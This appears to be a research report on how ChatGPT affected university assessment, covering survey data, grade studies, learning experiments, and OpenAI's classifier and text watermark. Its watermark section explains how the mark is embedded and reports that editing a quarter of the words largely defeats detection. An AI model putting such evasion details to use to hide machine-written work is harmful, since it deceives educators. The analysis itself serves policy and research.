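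| Dehouche, 2021 | The misuse, and outdated ideas of plagiarism | No | Already possible | Readers of an academic journal | – |
| OpenAI's usage guidelines, probably 2021–22 | The misuse | No | No | No | Essay-writing products banned |
| bakztfuture, probably 2021–22 | Wide use by students | No | During 2022 | Readers of OpenAI's forum | – |
| OpenAI's review, March 2022 | No | No | No | No | Limits on length, for fear of propaganda |
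| Sharples, 2022 | The misuse and its effect on assessment | Only the price | Already beginning | Educators | – |
| Woodcock, October 2022 | The misuse | Two students | Already happening | General readers | – |

OpenAI named a misuse, students handing in fraudulent essays, but Sharples named its societal effect, which was that nobody would be able to detect them. A dean who reads OpenAI's warning may conclude that the university needs better policing. If she reads Sharples's, she has to consider whether to keep setting essays at all.

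The "Sized" column is the weakest, although Sharples had the material for a rough estimate. He cited a finding that 15.7% of surveyed students admitted paying someone to write an assignment. That cost real money and meant dealing with a stranger, so a tool that does the job in seconds for pennies would probably tempt more students. This estimate is crude, and students who admit to paying once may not do it often, but it would still have given a university reason to plan for dozens of machine-written essays in a large course rather than one or two.

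The warnings came late for most universities. Sharples's article appeared in August, when many would already have planned their autumn courses, and the problem was known only at universities where staff had read him or one of the few other writers who raised it. OpenAI could have reached far more of them. Solaiman and colleagues had written in 2019 that misuse "in the wild" would require the company to "alert affected stakeholders", but did not say how. The two students in Motherboard's report were an example of such misuse, but OpenAI's review of March 2022 and its launch post for ChatGPT contain no alert to universities.

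### Would any list of harms have included essays?

The GPT-3 paper mentions essays in a list of only six possible harms, so OpenAI perhaps deserves some credit for the prediction. A much longer list would have been likely to include the right harm by chance. Essays make up a sixth of the list, a far larger share than they got in the rest of the paper. The sentence that introduces the list deserves less credit because it covers "any socially harmful activity that relies on generating text", which no event could prove wrong. The phrase "changes to the essay writing process", in the 2021 record of a discussion about models like GPT-3, is also too vague to test, since the changes could have been good, bad or trivial.

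A list helps people prepare only if someone works out which entries to worry about. OpenAI's researchers could have considered, for each of the six entries, how reliable the text had to be and how many people had a use for it. Essays would have ranked near the top, because millions of students have to write them and can correct a flawed draft themselves. Instead, the researchers investigated the groups that security experts were already watching.

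Dehouche and Sharples wrote about plagiarism and essays specifically, so the objection about long lists does not apply to them. Both had also generated an essay and run it through plagiarism checkers, an experiment that any reader with an internet connection could have repeated in 2022. That makes luck a less likely explanation for their success, although thousands of people write about AI and a search years later will find the few who were right. The number of similar warnings in 2022 overstates how many people foresaw the problem independently, because some of the writers were following Sharples. The Sydney article, for example, credits his thread.

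There were also reasons to doubt that much would change. In the thread that bakztfuture started, a university lecturer said they had tested GPT-3 on scientific writing and found it "absolutely useless", at least in science and engineering. Sharples had shown that it made up its sources. Anyone in a supported country had been able to sign up for GPT-3 for about a year, and universities had not changed how they assessed students, so a sensible observer might have expected the problem to grow slowly. This reasoning was sound only if universities could notice essays written with GPT-3. Plagiarism checkers did not flag them, and the professors in EduRef's test gave them ordinary grades, so the lack of a response from universities was weak evidence that few students were cheating this way.

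## What did ChatGPT change in university assessment?

Universities had hardly reacted to GPT-3, but they reacted to ChatGPT within weeks. It came out near the end of the autumn term, twelve days before exams finished at the large Texas university studied in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026). In early January 2023, New York City's school system blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks. The same month, Sciences Po in Paris forbade students to use it in written work without disclosing it, and the Group of Eight, an association of Australian research universities, said its members would set more supervised pen-and-paper exams. Outright bans soon lost favour. New York dropped its ban in May, and in July the Russell Group of 24 leading British universities published principles that committed them to teaching students how to use AI.

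The pandemic had left universities unusually exposed to ChatGPT because they had to let students sit exams at home. Until 2020 most exams were supervised, so students could not easily have consulted a chatbot. According to *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024), many British universities kept home exams after the pandemic, partly to please students and partly to save the cost of exam rooms. Others had returned to exam halls before ChatGPT appeared, so not every supervised exam since 2022 is a response to it, which makes its effect harder to measure.

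People often conflate four questions about university assessment since ChatGPT's release: how many students use AI for assessed work, how much of that use breaks the rules, whether marks still measure ability, and whether students learn less. The evidence supports a different answer to each.

### Use for assessed work

The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, has surveyed full-time undergraduates every year since 2024. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports the latest survey, in which a polling company questioned 1,054 students in December 2025.

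| Share of UK undergraduates who | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| have used generative AI in any way for assessed work | 53% | 89% | 94% |
| have edited AI-written text and put it in their work | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| have put AI-written text straight into their work | 3% | 8% | 12% |

Chatbot use rose from about half of students to 88% (Freeman, 2025, *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*) in a single year, but the top row counts anyone who has used a chatbot for an assignment even once. In 2026 the most common uses were explaining a concept (61%) and summarising an article (49%), so the 94% is weak evidence of how many essays chatbots write.

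The bottom row measures the problem with the take-home essay more directly. The figure quadrupled in two years but is still only one student in eight. It is also a share of students rather than essays, so a student who pasted in one paragraph in her first year counts as much as one who generates everything she submits.

These figures have some weaknesses. HEPI used a different polling company for the first round and has added new answer options every year, and Stephenson and Armstrong advise caution in comparing the rounds. The sponsor, Kortext, sells an AI study tool. Students also have a reason to under-report pasting, since in many courses it means admitting to an offence. Records of internet traffic avoid that problem, but they don't show whether students used ChatGPT for coursework. Scarfe and colleagues cite a freedom of information request showing that the University of Glasgow's network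 logged more than 150,000 connections to ChatGPT between May and August 2023.

### Rule-breaking

Whether a use of AI counts as cheating depends on the university and often on the course. Asking a chatbot to restructure a draft may follow the instructions in one course and be misconduct in another. In the 2026 survey, 37% of students agreed that their university encouraged them to use AI, and 36% disagreed. The share who said their university provided AI tools had risen from 9% to 38% in two years. 15% of students considered it acceptable even to paste in AI text unedited.

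Universities' own records include only the cheating they can prove. The Guardian asked 155 British universities for their figures for *Revealed*, an investigation published in June 2025. They had proved almost 7,000 cases of cheating with AI in 2023–24, or 5.1 for every 1,000 students. More than a quarter of the universities that replied did not yet record AI cases separately, so the true total was higher. Cases are clearly rising. Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* (2024) reported that suspected cases had risen as much as fifteenfold at some institutions, and BBC's *Are Scottish students using AI to cheat their way to a degree?* counted more than 600 accused students in Scotland in one year, 121% more than in 2023. But cases can rise because students cheat more, because staff look harder, or because universities start recording AI cases separately.

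A comparison with survey answers gives a rough idea of how much AI misconduct universities miss. In HEPI's 2024 survey, 30 students per 1,000 said they had put AI-written text straight into assessed work. If all of them were breaking the rules, universities proved roughly one case for every six students who admitted it. The comparison is loose because the survey question covered any time in the past and one student can account for several cases. It also leaves out students who did not admit it and those who edited the text first.

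Scarfe and colleagues tested whether markers would notice exam answers written by AI. In the summer of 2023 they had the University of Reading create accounts for 33 fictitious students, whom they entered for the at-home exams of five modules across all three years of the psychology degree. Four of the modules set either short answers of up to 200 words or a 1,500-word essay that students had eight hours to write, and the final-year module also set an essay. For every question, the researchers gave GPT-4 a standard prompt and submitted its answers without improving them or discarding weak ones. They submitted 63 scripts alongside 1,134 real ones.

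The markers did not know about the experiment, but they knew about ChatGPT, which colleagues were discussing constantly, and the department had told them to look out for answers that seemed "too good to be true". They flagged four of the 63 GPT-4 scripts, mentioning AI in only two cases, so 94% went undetected. Those undetected scripts scored about half a degree class higher than the real students' work, or roughly five marks out of 100. The researchers also repeatedly drew random groups of real scripts, each the same size as the GPT-4 group, and GPT-4's median mark was higher in 83.4% of the draws.

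GPT-4 did worse than the students in one module, the final-year one, where it beat the random groups in only 19% of draws. Advanced work may still have been beyond it, but the researchers submitted only three scripts for that module. The experiment covered a single degree at one university, which used no AI-text detector in its marking. Some of the real students had probably used AI too, which makes the comparison of marks less clear. The experiment also used GPT-4, which was stronger than the model behind the original ChatGPT. These limitations do little to weaken the main result, that a student who made no effort to hide the use of AI would probably have gone undetected. The experiment was not designed to find out how many students did so.

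There is also evidence that cheating did not become more common, although many people had expected a surge. Victor Lee and Denise Pope, education researchers at Stanford University, surveyed American high-school students before and after ChatGPT's release. In the years before the release, 60 to 70% of students admitted to cheating in some way in the previous month. In 2023 the share was about the same or slightly lower.

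Students who would have cheated anyway may have changed their method. The Guardian's figures fit this explanation. Universities had been proving 19 cases of plagiarism per 1,000 students, but in 2023–24 they proved only 15.2. Adding AI cases brought that year's total to about 20 per 1,000, barely above the earlier rate for plagiarism alone. The change of method still matters a great deal to universities, because they could find copied passages with software but mostly cannot find generated ones.

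Surveys like Lee and Pope's can also miss an increase in cheating. They count students who cheated at least once, so if the same two-thirds cheat five times a month instead of once, the rate doesn't change. Students who don't regard a chatbot's help as cheating won't report it. The 2023 surveys also covered schools in ChatGPT's first year, when HEPI's figures suggest that only about half of British undergraduates were using AI for assessed work. These surveys are good evidence against the claim that ChatGPT suddenly turned honest students into cheats, but weaker evidence about universities in 2026.

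### Marks and ability

If chatbots let students hand in competent work that they could not have produced themselves, marks should rise most in courses that rely on unsupervised work. Economists have looked for this pattern using difference-in-differences. They measure how much marks changed after ChatGPT's release in two groups of courses, one more exposed to AI than the other, and subtract one change from the other. A general drift towards higher marks affects both groups, so it cancels out. The method fails if something else changed marks more in one group than in the other at the same time.

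Chirikov followed 319 courses at the Texas university in every autumn term from 2018 to 2025, covering 507,076 enrolments. He used a language model to list the tasks students had to do from each course's August 2022 syllabus, written three months before ChatGPT's release, and calculated the share that involved writing or coding. After 2022, the share of A grades rose 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of such tasks than in one with none.

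Few courses are at either extreme, so the effect on a typical course is smaller than the headline figure of 13 points. Writing and coding made up 24% of tasks on average, which implies an effect of about 3 points (24% of 13). Across all the courses, the average share of A grades rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025.

Higher grades could also mean that students were learning more with AI's help, or that stronger students were choosing these courses. The most persuasive part of Chirikov's study tests this by comparing courses that gave homework different weight. Students who had learned more would do better in supervised exams as well as in homework. But in courses where homework counted for little, exposure to AI made almost no difference to the share of A grades (1.7 points, which could easily be chance). The effect was 16 points larger where homework counted for a lot. Grades also did not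 rise in courses with many oral presentations, which a chatbot cannot give for a student.

Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, in *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, found a similar rise at a leading Israeli university. Weaker students gained most, so the gap between their marks and those of stronger students narrowed. In Texas, by contrast, the change was at the top, where students who would have got an A minus or a B plus got an A.

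*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the studies, found no clear effect. The researchers used the records of 138,386 students at a public university in the American Midwest. They measured how much of each course's final grade came from unsupervised work, such as essays, homework and take-home exams. They took this measure from 2019 syllabuses so that instructors' later changes would not affect it. Their main analysis covers about 1.2 million grades in 1,391 courses.

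They worried that the pandemic could pass for an effect of ChatGPT, since it had also changed grading, and courses returned to normal at different speeds. They handled this with a simple formula:

effect of AI = β₁ − λβ₂

Here β₁ is the change in grades in the more exposed courses, relative to other courses, from the years before the pandemic to the years after ChatGPT. β₂ is the same change from the years before the pandemic to the pandemic years, 2020 to 2022. λ is the share of the pandemic's effect that lasted, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Suppose, with invented figures, that β₂ is −0.04 grade points and β₁ is 0.03. If none of the pandemic's effect lasted, AI added 0.03 points. If all of it lasted, AI added 0.07, because it also offset the 0.04-point drop.

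Nobody knows the true value of λ, so Zumel Dumlao and colleagues calculated results at both extremes and drew a conclusion only where the two results agreed. The results for grades did not agree, because the effect was indistinguishable from zero at one extreme and small but positive at the other. The researchers could rule out an average effect above 0.11 on a four-point scale, which is less than half the step from a B minus to a B. They also found no sign that students with weak or strong earlier records had benefited more than others.

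The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues put the results on a common scale and found that most of the differences between them could be due to chance. They also point out that the Israeli result disappears in the strictest versions of the analysis, which keep only courses that did not switch between home and supervised assessment. A small rise in grades would be consistent with all three studies. The researchers disagree about whether a rise of that size makes grades less informative. Chirikov thinks it does, because an employer learns less from an A when more students have one. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues think a fraction of a grade step is too little to matter yet.

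Average grades cannot settle this, because they can stay level while becoming less informative. An instructor who always gives A grades to the best fifth of the class will keep doing so even if different students now submit the best essays. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues therefore also checked whether students who had arrived with high standardised test scores still got better grades. They did, and the link had not detectably weakened in the exposed courses. This is somewhat reassuring, but test scores from school show how well prepared students were at 18, while a grade is supposed to show how well they have since learned the course material. To find out whether it still does, a university would have to examine the same students on the same material with and without supervision.

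### Learning

Cheating does not always prevent learning, and even permitted use of a chatbot can reduce how much a student learns if the chatbot does the hard thinking. Researchers have studied chatbots' effect on learning mainly through experiments with practice problems, in which they can decide who gets the AI.

The best-known experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), found harm. It involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, the teacher gave a lesson, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam on the same kinds of problem without any help. During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes. A second had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was given the correct solutions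 and instructions from teachers to offer hints rather than answers.

During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, reports from the chat logs that most pupils with GPT Base asked for the answer and copied it, though it was right only 51% of the time. They still believed they had learned as much as everyone else.

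That belief may matter for universities, since a student who overestimates what she has learned has no reason to stop. Stephenson and Armstrong describe a similar result from an experiment in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients. Students who used an AI tool without feedback from lecturers scored lowest and were the most confident, while those who had both the tool and feedback did best.

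Some of the harm in the Turkish experiment may have come from the model's wrong answers. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so pupils who copy from them would copy sound reasoning but have even less incentive to check it. The experiment doesn't show which effect would matter more, and it covered only four lessons in one subject at one school.

Other experiments have found gains. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Each student took one lesson in class, with group exercises and instructors to help, and another at home with an AI tutor that the course team had built to follow the same teaching methods. The median gain in test scores was more than twice as large with the tutor, and students spent less time on the lesson. The comparison was demanding,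 since Miller described the course to the Harvard Gazette (2024) as already "very, very well taught". In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a trial with 274 participants, people who received worked maths hints from ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. People who received hints from human tutors improved slightly less than the ChatGPT group, but the difference could have been due to chance.

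These results are consistent if the effect depends on whether the AI does the work or makes the student do it. The Harvard tutor and GPT Tutor were designed to withhold answers. ChatGPT as released gave the answer to anyone who asked, so GPT Base is the better guide to the effect of the release, at least for students in a hurry.

No one has shown, however, that university students as a whole have learned less since 2022. *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026) points out that most research on AI and learning consists of short experiments. Essays also differ from maths exercises, because a student can learn from the reading even if a chatbot writes the text. In the grade data, Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found no fall in students' reported understanding of their subjects in the more exposed courses, but the Turkish pupils also felt that they understood.

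### New forms of assessment

Universities can respond to a chatbot that writes essays mainly by watching students work, questioning them in person, or allowing AI and setting tasks that are worth doing with it. The share of students who agreed that assessment at their university had changed a lot in response to AI rose from 56% in HEPI's 2025 survey to 65% in its 2026 survey. About one in ten disagreed.

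Scarfe and colleagues acknowledge that supervised exams are the simplest answer, but they doubt that universities can keep AI out for good and expect that assessment will have to include it. Supervised exams do not replace coursework, which tests whether a student can research a topic over several weeks. They also need rooms and invigilators when many British universities are short of money, and they can be harder on students with mental-health conditions or family duties. Oral exams can cover coursework, because a student who has not written an essay will struggle to defend it, but they take more time as classes grow. At fifteen minutes per student, a course of 200 needs 50 hours of oral exams. Supervising a written exam takes perhaps an afternoon, though marking the papers takes more time.

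Australia has gone furthest in treating this as a national issue. In 2024 its higher-education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency, asked every institution for a plan to deal with generative AI. The University of Sydney, whose teaching staff had read Danny Liu's GPT-3-written article on the future of the essay, divided its assessments into two "lanes". In secure assessments, staff supervise students and decide which tools they may use. In open assessments, students may use AI, and the university now accepts that it cannot stop them. It introduced these rules during 2025.

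The drawback of this system is that an essay written at home can no longer certify on its own that a student has learned something. The essay becomes mainly a way to learn, and the university needs enough secure assessments in each degree to vouch for its graduates. That means redesigning whole programmes instead of leaving each lecturer to adjust one assignment. But the system also removes the contradiction of a ban on AI at home that binds only the students who choose to obey it.

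British universities have moved in a similar direction with less central planning. HEPI's *What UK university AI policies actually do* (2026) analysed 96 institutions and classed 83 of their policies as mainly about education and only four as mainly about detection. However, it relied on keyword counts, and "misconduct" appeared 570 times, second only to "learning" at 690. Departments can also keep setting the same essays under a policy that emphasises learning. Stephenson and Armstrong recommend that universities combine assessments that exclude AI with others that expect students to use it, which is close to Sydney's approach.

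Syllabuses are better evidence of what instructors do. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues compared the same courses at one university over time and found that the share of the grade that came from unsupervised work peaked during the pandemic and then fell. The decline began before ChatGPT, so it cannot all be a response to AI. In 2025, unsupervised work still made up more of the grade in a typical course than it had before the pandemic. The Texas university Chirikov studied never told its instructors what to do about AI, and by 2025, 63% of the courses in the study had an AI policy in the syllabus.

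Assessment has become worse for some honest students, even at universities where marks stayed accurate. A few students told HEPI that their exams had become harder without any extra support. Others had never used AI to write but worried that an AI-text detector would accuse them, and one said they avoided certain words in essays for that reason.

### What a forecaster in 2022 had to get right

The fairest test of a forecast from the summer of 2022 is whether a university could have acted on it and been glad afterwards. By that standard, a forecaster had to predict both that markers would be unable to recognise machine-written work and that too many students would have access to AI tools for a university to deal with them one by one. Either prediction alone would have called for a much smaller response. If markers could spot the essays, more students using AI would only have meant more disciplinary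 hearings, and if few students had the tools, universities could have treated the problem as they treated essay mills.

Mike Sharples got the first of these right. He also foresaw that institutions would resist the tools before accommodating them, though they did so sooner than "belatedly" suggests. A good forecast of the second would have said that about half of students would use AI for assessed work within roughly a year of an easy-to-use chatbot's release, and nearly all of them within three years. Nobody published such figures. The date was even harder to predict, because it depended on when a company would put a chatbot on a free web page, and outsiders could not know OpenAI's plans.

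It would be unfair to expect a correct forecast about grades or learning, since after three years of data researchers still disagree about the effect on grades and have hardly measured the effect on learning. Some confident predictions would have been wrong. Judging by what students admit, far fewer than half hand in unedited machine text, and the take-home essay is still in use in 2026.

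## Did releasing first and correcting later work for education?

Two months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI responded to the essay problem with guidance for teachers and a free tool for detecting machine-written text. The tool made so many mistakes that the company withdrew it within six months. OpenAI had also developed a hidden watermark, but did not use it until October 2026, when European law required one. Meanwhile, universities had to adapt largely on their own.

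Under a general policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases successive systems and corrects problems as real use reveals them. Education is a good test of this policy because the problem appeared immediately and OpenAI heard about it within weeks.

### The case for learning from use

OpenAI set out the basic argument for releasing first in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), writing that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because no developer can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. Aleksander Madry of OpenAI also said in a statement to US senators that the company learns which safeguards to build by watching how people actually misuse its models.

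OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post about preparing for AI that is generally smarter than humans, gives two more reasons for this policy. Early systems are weak, so people can find out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". A gradual transition also gives institutions time to adapt. The company wrote that it would change its plans if the harms of release, including social and economic disruption, came to outweigh the benefits.

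OpenAI restated the policy later in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It had once expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated GPT-2 with more caution than the model's abilities warranted. It now expects a long series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks experience with each one is the best preparation for the next. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

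ChatGPT's first months partly support the case for releasing first and correcting later. OpenAI's staff had guessed that it would have at most 100,000 users in its first week, and no internal test would have corrected that guess. The early release also let universities encounter a weaker chatbot before GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Under OpenAI's earlier plan, they would have faced GPT-4 first.

The argument about low stakes works less well for essays, because it assumes that a weaker model causes less disruption. A model can disrupt essay assessment once it writes well enough to pass, and GPT-3 had already earned passing grades. Most of the disruption therefore came with the first easy-to-use chatbot, and later improvements added less.

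ChatGPT's release also didn't match OpenAI's policy as the company described it in April 2023, which was to release systems gradually "to a steadily broadening group of people". The chatbot was open to the general public from the first day, although programmers had already used the underlying models for months.

### Who bears the cost of the lesson?

Critics of this approach object that many of the people it burdens never agreed to take part. A lecturer who had never opened ChatGPT still had to rewrite a course because of it, and a student who wrote every word herself could be suspected of using it. OpenAI wrote that the people its technology affects should have "a significant say" in its development. It also argued, plausibly, that people contribute more to such discussions once they have used the tools. But its staff began talking to teachers about ChatGPT only after its release, too late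 to discuss whether or when to release it.

If a developer knows that a release will cause problems that others have to fix, it can at least tell them early and help with the work. A strict requirement of consent is harder to justify, because it would let any university veto a product that millions of other people want. Society doesn't ask the makers of calculators or search engines to get such consent.

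The critics' other objection is that nobody can take back a release to millions of people. OpenAI ran ChatGPT on its own computers and could have switched it off, but students would still have known what a chatbot could do, and rivals were building their own. By August 2024, as Willison (2024) noted, a student determined to cheat could choose among several capable models from different companies. Since OpenAI could not restore the earlier situation, the case for its policy depends on how quickly it offered corrections and how well they worked.

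| Date | What OpenAI did | Time since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2023 | Published preliminary guidance for educators and a text classifier | 2 months |
| 20 July 2023 | Withdrew the classifier | Nearly 8 months |
| By September 2023 | Published a fuller teaching guide and an FAQ | 9 months |
| May 2024 | Launched ChatGPT Edu, a version for universities | 18 months |
| July 2025 | Added study mode | 32 months |
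| October 2026 | Announced a text watermark for users in the EU | 46 months |

### Guidance and a classifier

*ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat* (O'Brien and Gecker, 2023) described the January announcement as an attempt to shed ChatGPT's reputation as a "freewheeling cheating machine". School districts in New York, Los Angeles and elsewhere had started to block the site. OpenAI said it had been working on guidelines for educators for several weeks, which suggests it began only after the launch. Lama Ahmad, a policy researcher at the company, said it wanted to give schools the information to decide about ChatGPT without pushing them either way.

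Much of that information was about how teachers could use the product. Christian's *Educator considerations for ChatGPT* preserves an extract from the first guidance, which suggests drafting lesson plans, designing quiz questions and adapting materials to different reading levels. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Releases Educators' Guide for Teaching With AI* (2023) reports that the September guide included the example of a professor whose students practised arguing against the chatbot. These ideas may well have been useful, but they did not help lecturers decide what to do with suspicious essays. OpenAI left the larger question to teachers, writing in its *Educator FAQ* that "the education community is where the best answers will come from".

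The classifier was an AI-text detector, meant to help with the suspicious essays by estimating whether a model had written them. OpenAI made it by training a language model on pairs of texts about the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI system. A teacher pasted in a passage, and the tool rated it on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "likely" AI-generated. The rating came without reasons that a teacher could give a student. Jan Leike told O'Brien and Gecker that even the tool's makers did not know what patterns it relied on.

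OpenAI was open about its classifier's weaknesses. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier correctly labelled 26% of AI-written texts as likely AI-written, but gave the same label to 9% of human-written texts. It was very unreliable on passages shorter than 1,000 characters and did worse in other languages, and people could evade it by editing the text. OpenAI told users not to base decisions mainly on its results.

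In a class of 200 students where a chatbot wrote 40 of the essays, the classifier would flag about 10 of those 40 (26%) and about 14 of the 160 honest ones (9%). If a lecturer accused all 24 flagged students, most of them would be innocent, and about 30 chatbot-written essays would go unnoticed. Passing the check would lower the chance that a chatbot had written an essay only from 20% to 17%.

The result depends heavily on how common machine-written essays are. If p is their share of the class, t the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of honest essays it flags by mistake, then

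share of flags that are correct = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

At OpenAI's rates, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if a chatbot wrote at least 26% of the essays. In a class where it wrote 12%, only 28% of the flags would be correct. OpenAI's challenge set may have been harder than ordinary coursework. If so, the tool would have done better in practice, but nobody could know by how much.

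In a case study for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies on good practice, OpenAI (2024) explained why it had published such a weak detector. Educators and others had asked for clarity about detection, and other companies' detectors were already circulating without clear statements of their limits. OpenAI hoped to set an example by publishing an imperfect tool with its faults listed. It said it withdrew the tool because of its low accuracy and out of concern that people were relying on it for serious decisions despite the warnings.

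OpenAI had measured its detection tool's low accuracy before the launch. It learned from six months of use that users ignored the warnings. This is an example of learning from deployment, though a cautious person could have predicted that a worried teacher would act on the word "likely". Some schools were also making plans around the tool. A technology specialist in a Maryland school district told O'Brien and Gecker in January that he expected districts to unblock ChatGPT, especially once OpenAI's detection service was available.

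In the FAQ for teachers, OpenAI went on to say that AI-text detectors in general did not work reliably, but universities kept using them. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* reported that universities had run 65 million essays through a rival detector from the plagiarism-software company Turnitin in three months. If students had written 50 million of those essays themselves, even a 1% false-positive rate would have flagged half a million of them as AI-written.

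### The watermark OpenAI kept back

A watermark is a pattern a developer hides in a model's choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method for the company's own models. When several words would do equally well, such as "big" and "large", a model normally picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can check whether the words match the choices it would produce more often than expected by chance.

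In a simplified case where each choice is between two equally good words, a human writer would match the watermark key half the time. The chance of matching it 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so even a few paragraphs can give strong evidence. A person is very unlikely to produce a watermark's pattern by accident, whereas some people happen to share the typical style that a detector like OpenAI's classifier looks for.

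The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed this family of methods in 2022 while working at OpenAI. In a lecture he posted on his blog two days before ChatGPT's release, he said that the company had a working prototype and that it could help prevent academic plagiarism, among other things. So someone at OpenAI had already connected its models with student cheating and had a partial remedy, but OpenAI released ChatGPT without it.

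The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that OpenAI staff had argued about the watermark for roughly two years and that it had been ready for about a year. "It’s just a matter of pressing a button," one person said, in a passage quoted in OODA Loop's *There's a tool to catch students cheating with ChatGPT*. Willison quotes the newspaper's account of two surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023. In one, people around the world favoured a detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

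OpenAI gave its own reasons that month in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The watermark survived light paraphrasing, but a user could remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It might also stigmatise people who use AI to help write in a second language. OpenAI had also prioritised images and sound because it thought they carried higher risks, much as it had earlier studied propaganda before coursework.

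Each reason has some force, but the first is weaker than it seems. Many students who paste in a chatbot's text do so because they are short of time, and a watermark would have caught those who didn't disguise the text. They might have been a large group in 2023, when ChatGPT was by far the best-known chatbot. Willison's commercial explanation is more convincing. If only one company watermarks its text, it loses customers to companies that don't, and students cheat with those companies' models instead.

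A law that binds every company removes most of that disadvantage. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make generated text identifiable by machine, and a code of practice under it covers passages of more than about 150 words (200 tokens, which are words or parts of words), according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*. Anthropic, which signed the code in July 2026 along with about 190 others, announced in August that future Claude models would carry a watermark everywhere. OpenAI followed on 5 October with a system called textGrain, which *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents as a response to the Act.

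*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's test results. When set to wrongly flag about 1% of unwatermarked text, the detector recognised 95% of watermarked psychology passages of 400 tokens. The table applies these rates to the same class of 200, on the generous assumption that all 40 chatbot essays came from a watermarked OpenAI model.

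| Method | Machine-written essays caught, of 40 | Honest essays flagged, of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 2023 | 10 | 14 |
| textGrain, text left as generated | 38 | 1 or 2 |
| textGrain, a quarter of the words changed | 7 | 1 or 2 |

A full essay is longer than the test passages and would give the detector more evidence, so the last row may understate how well it would work. Editing still does a lot of damage because changing one word also disrupts the pattern in the words that follow. If each word choice depends on the previous four words (an invented figure), the pattern survives only where a word and the four before it are unchanged. After a student changes a quarter of the words at random, that is true of about 24% of the text (0.75⁵).

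Even an accurate watermark gives a university only part of the information it needs. Anthropic warns that the watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and many courses permit editing. Claude's translations also carry the mark, so a student who drafts an essay in Turkish and has Claude translate it would look the same as one who had Claude write the whole essay. This supports OpenAI's concern about people writing in a second language.

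Most lecturers cannot use textGrain. Rijo reports that OpenAI turns it on by default only for eligible users in the EU, so an American or British university gains little. Because of the risk of errors, OpenAI restricts the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, but it lets anyone check images and audio. Anthropic has promised a detection service but had not released one when it announced the watermark. In a May study of marking techniques, the European Commission (2026) treats accessibility, meaning how easily people can check a text and interpret the result, as a requirement separate from effectiveness. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson, who has since left OpenAI, was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.

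### Products for students and teachers

OpenAI also introduced ChatGPT Edu, a version that universities could provide to their staff and students. This may have reduced the advantage of those who could pay for better models, but it did not make essays more trustworthy. In January 2024 the company agreed to develop guidance for teenagers, parents and educators with the non-profit Common Sense Media. It later joined Microsoft and Anthropic in backing a $23 million training academy run by an American teachers' union. THE Journal's *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education* (2024) describes the academy, which began with schoolteachers.

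Study mode came closest to dealing with the harm to learning. When a student turns it on, ChatGPT asks questions and gives hints before it offers a solution. This resembles GPT Tutor, the version that avoided the harm in the Turkish maths experiment. OpenAI launched study mode almost two years after that experiment. Pupils in the GPT Tutor group could not switch to ordinary ChatGPT during the session, but students can turn study mode off at any time. It therefore helps those who want to learn but does little to stop others from having ChatGPT write their essays.

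OpenAI could not easily have made such a mode compulsory. It can't tell from a request for 1,500 words on the French Revolution whether the user is a student, a museum or a novelist. Refusing all such requests would inconvenience many legitimate users and send students to another chatbot.

### What developers learned about student use

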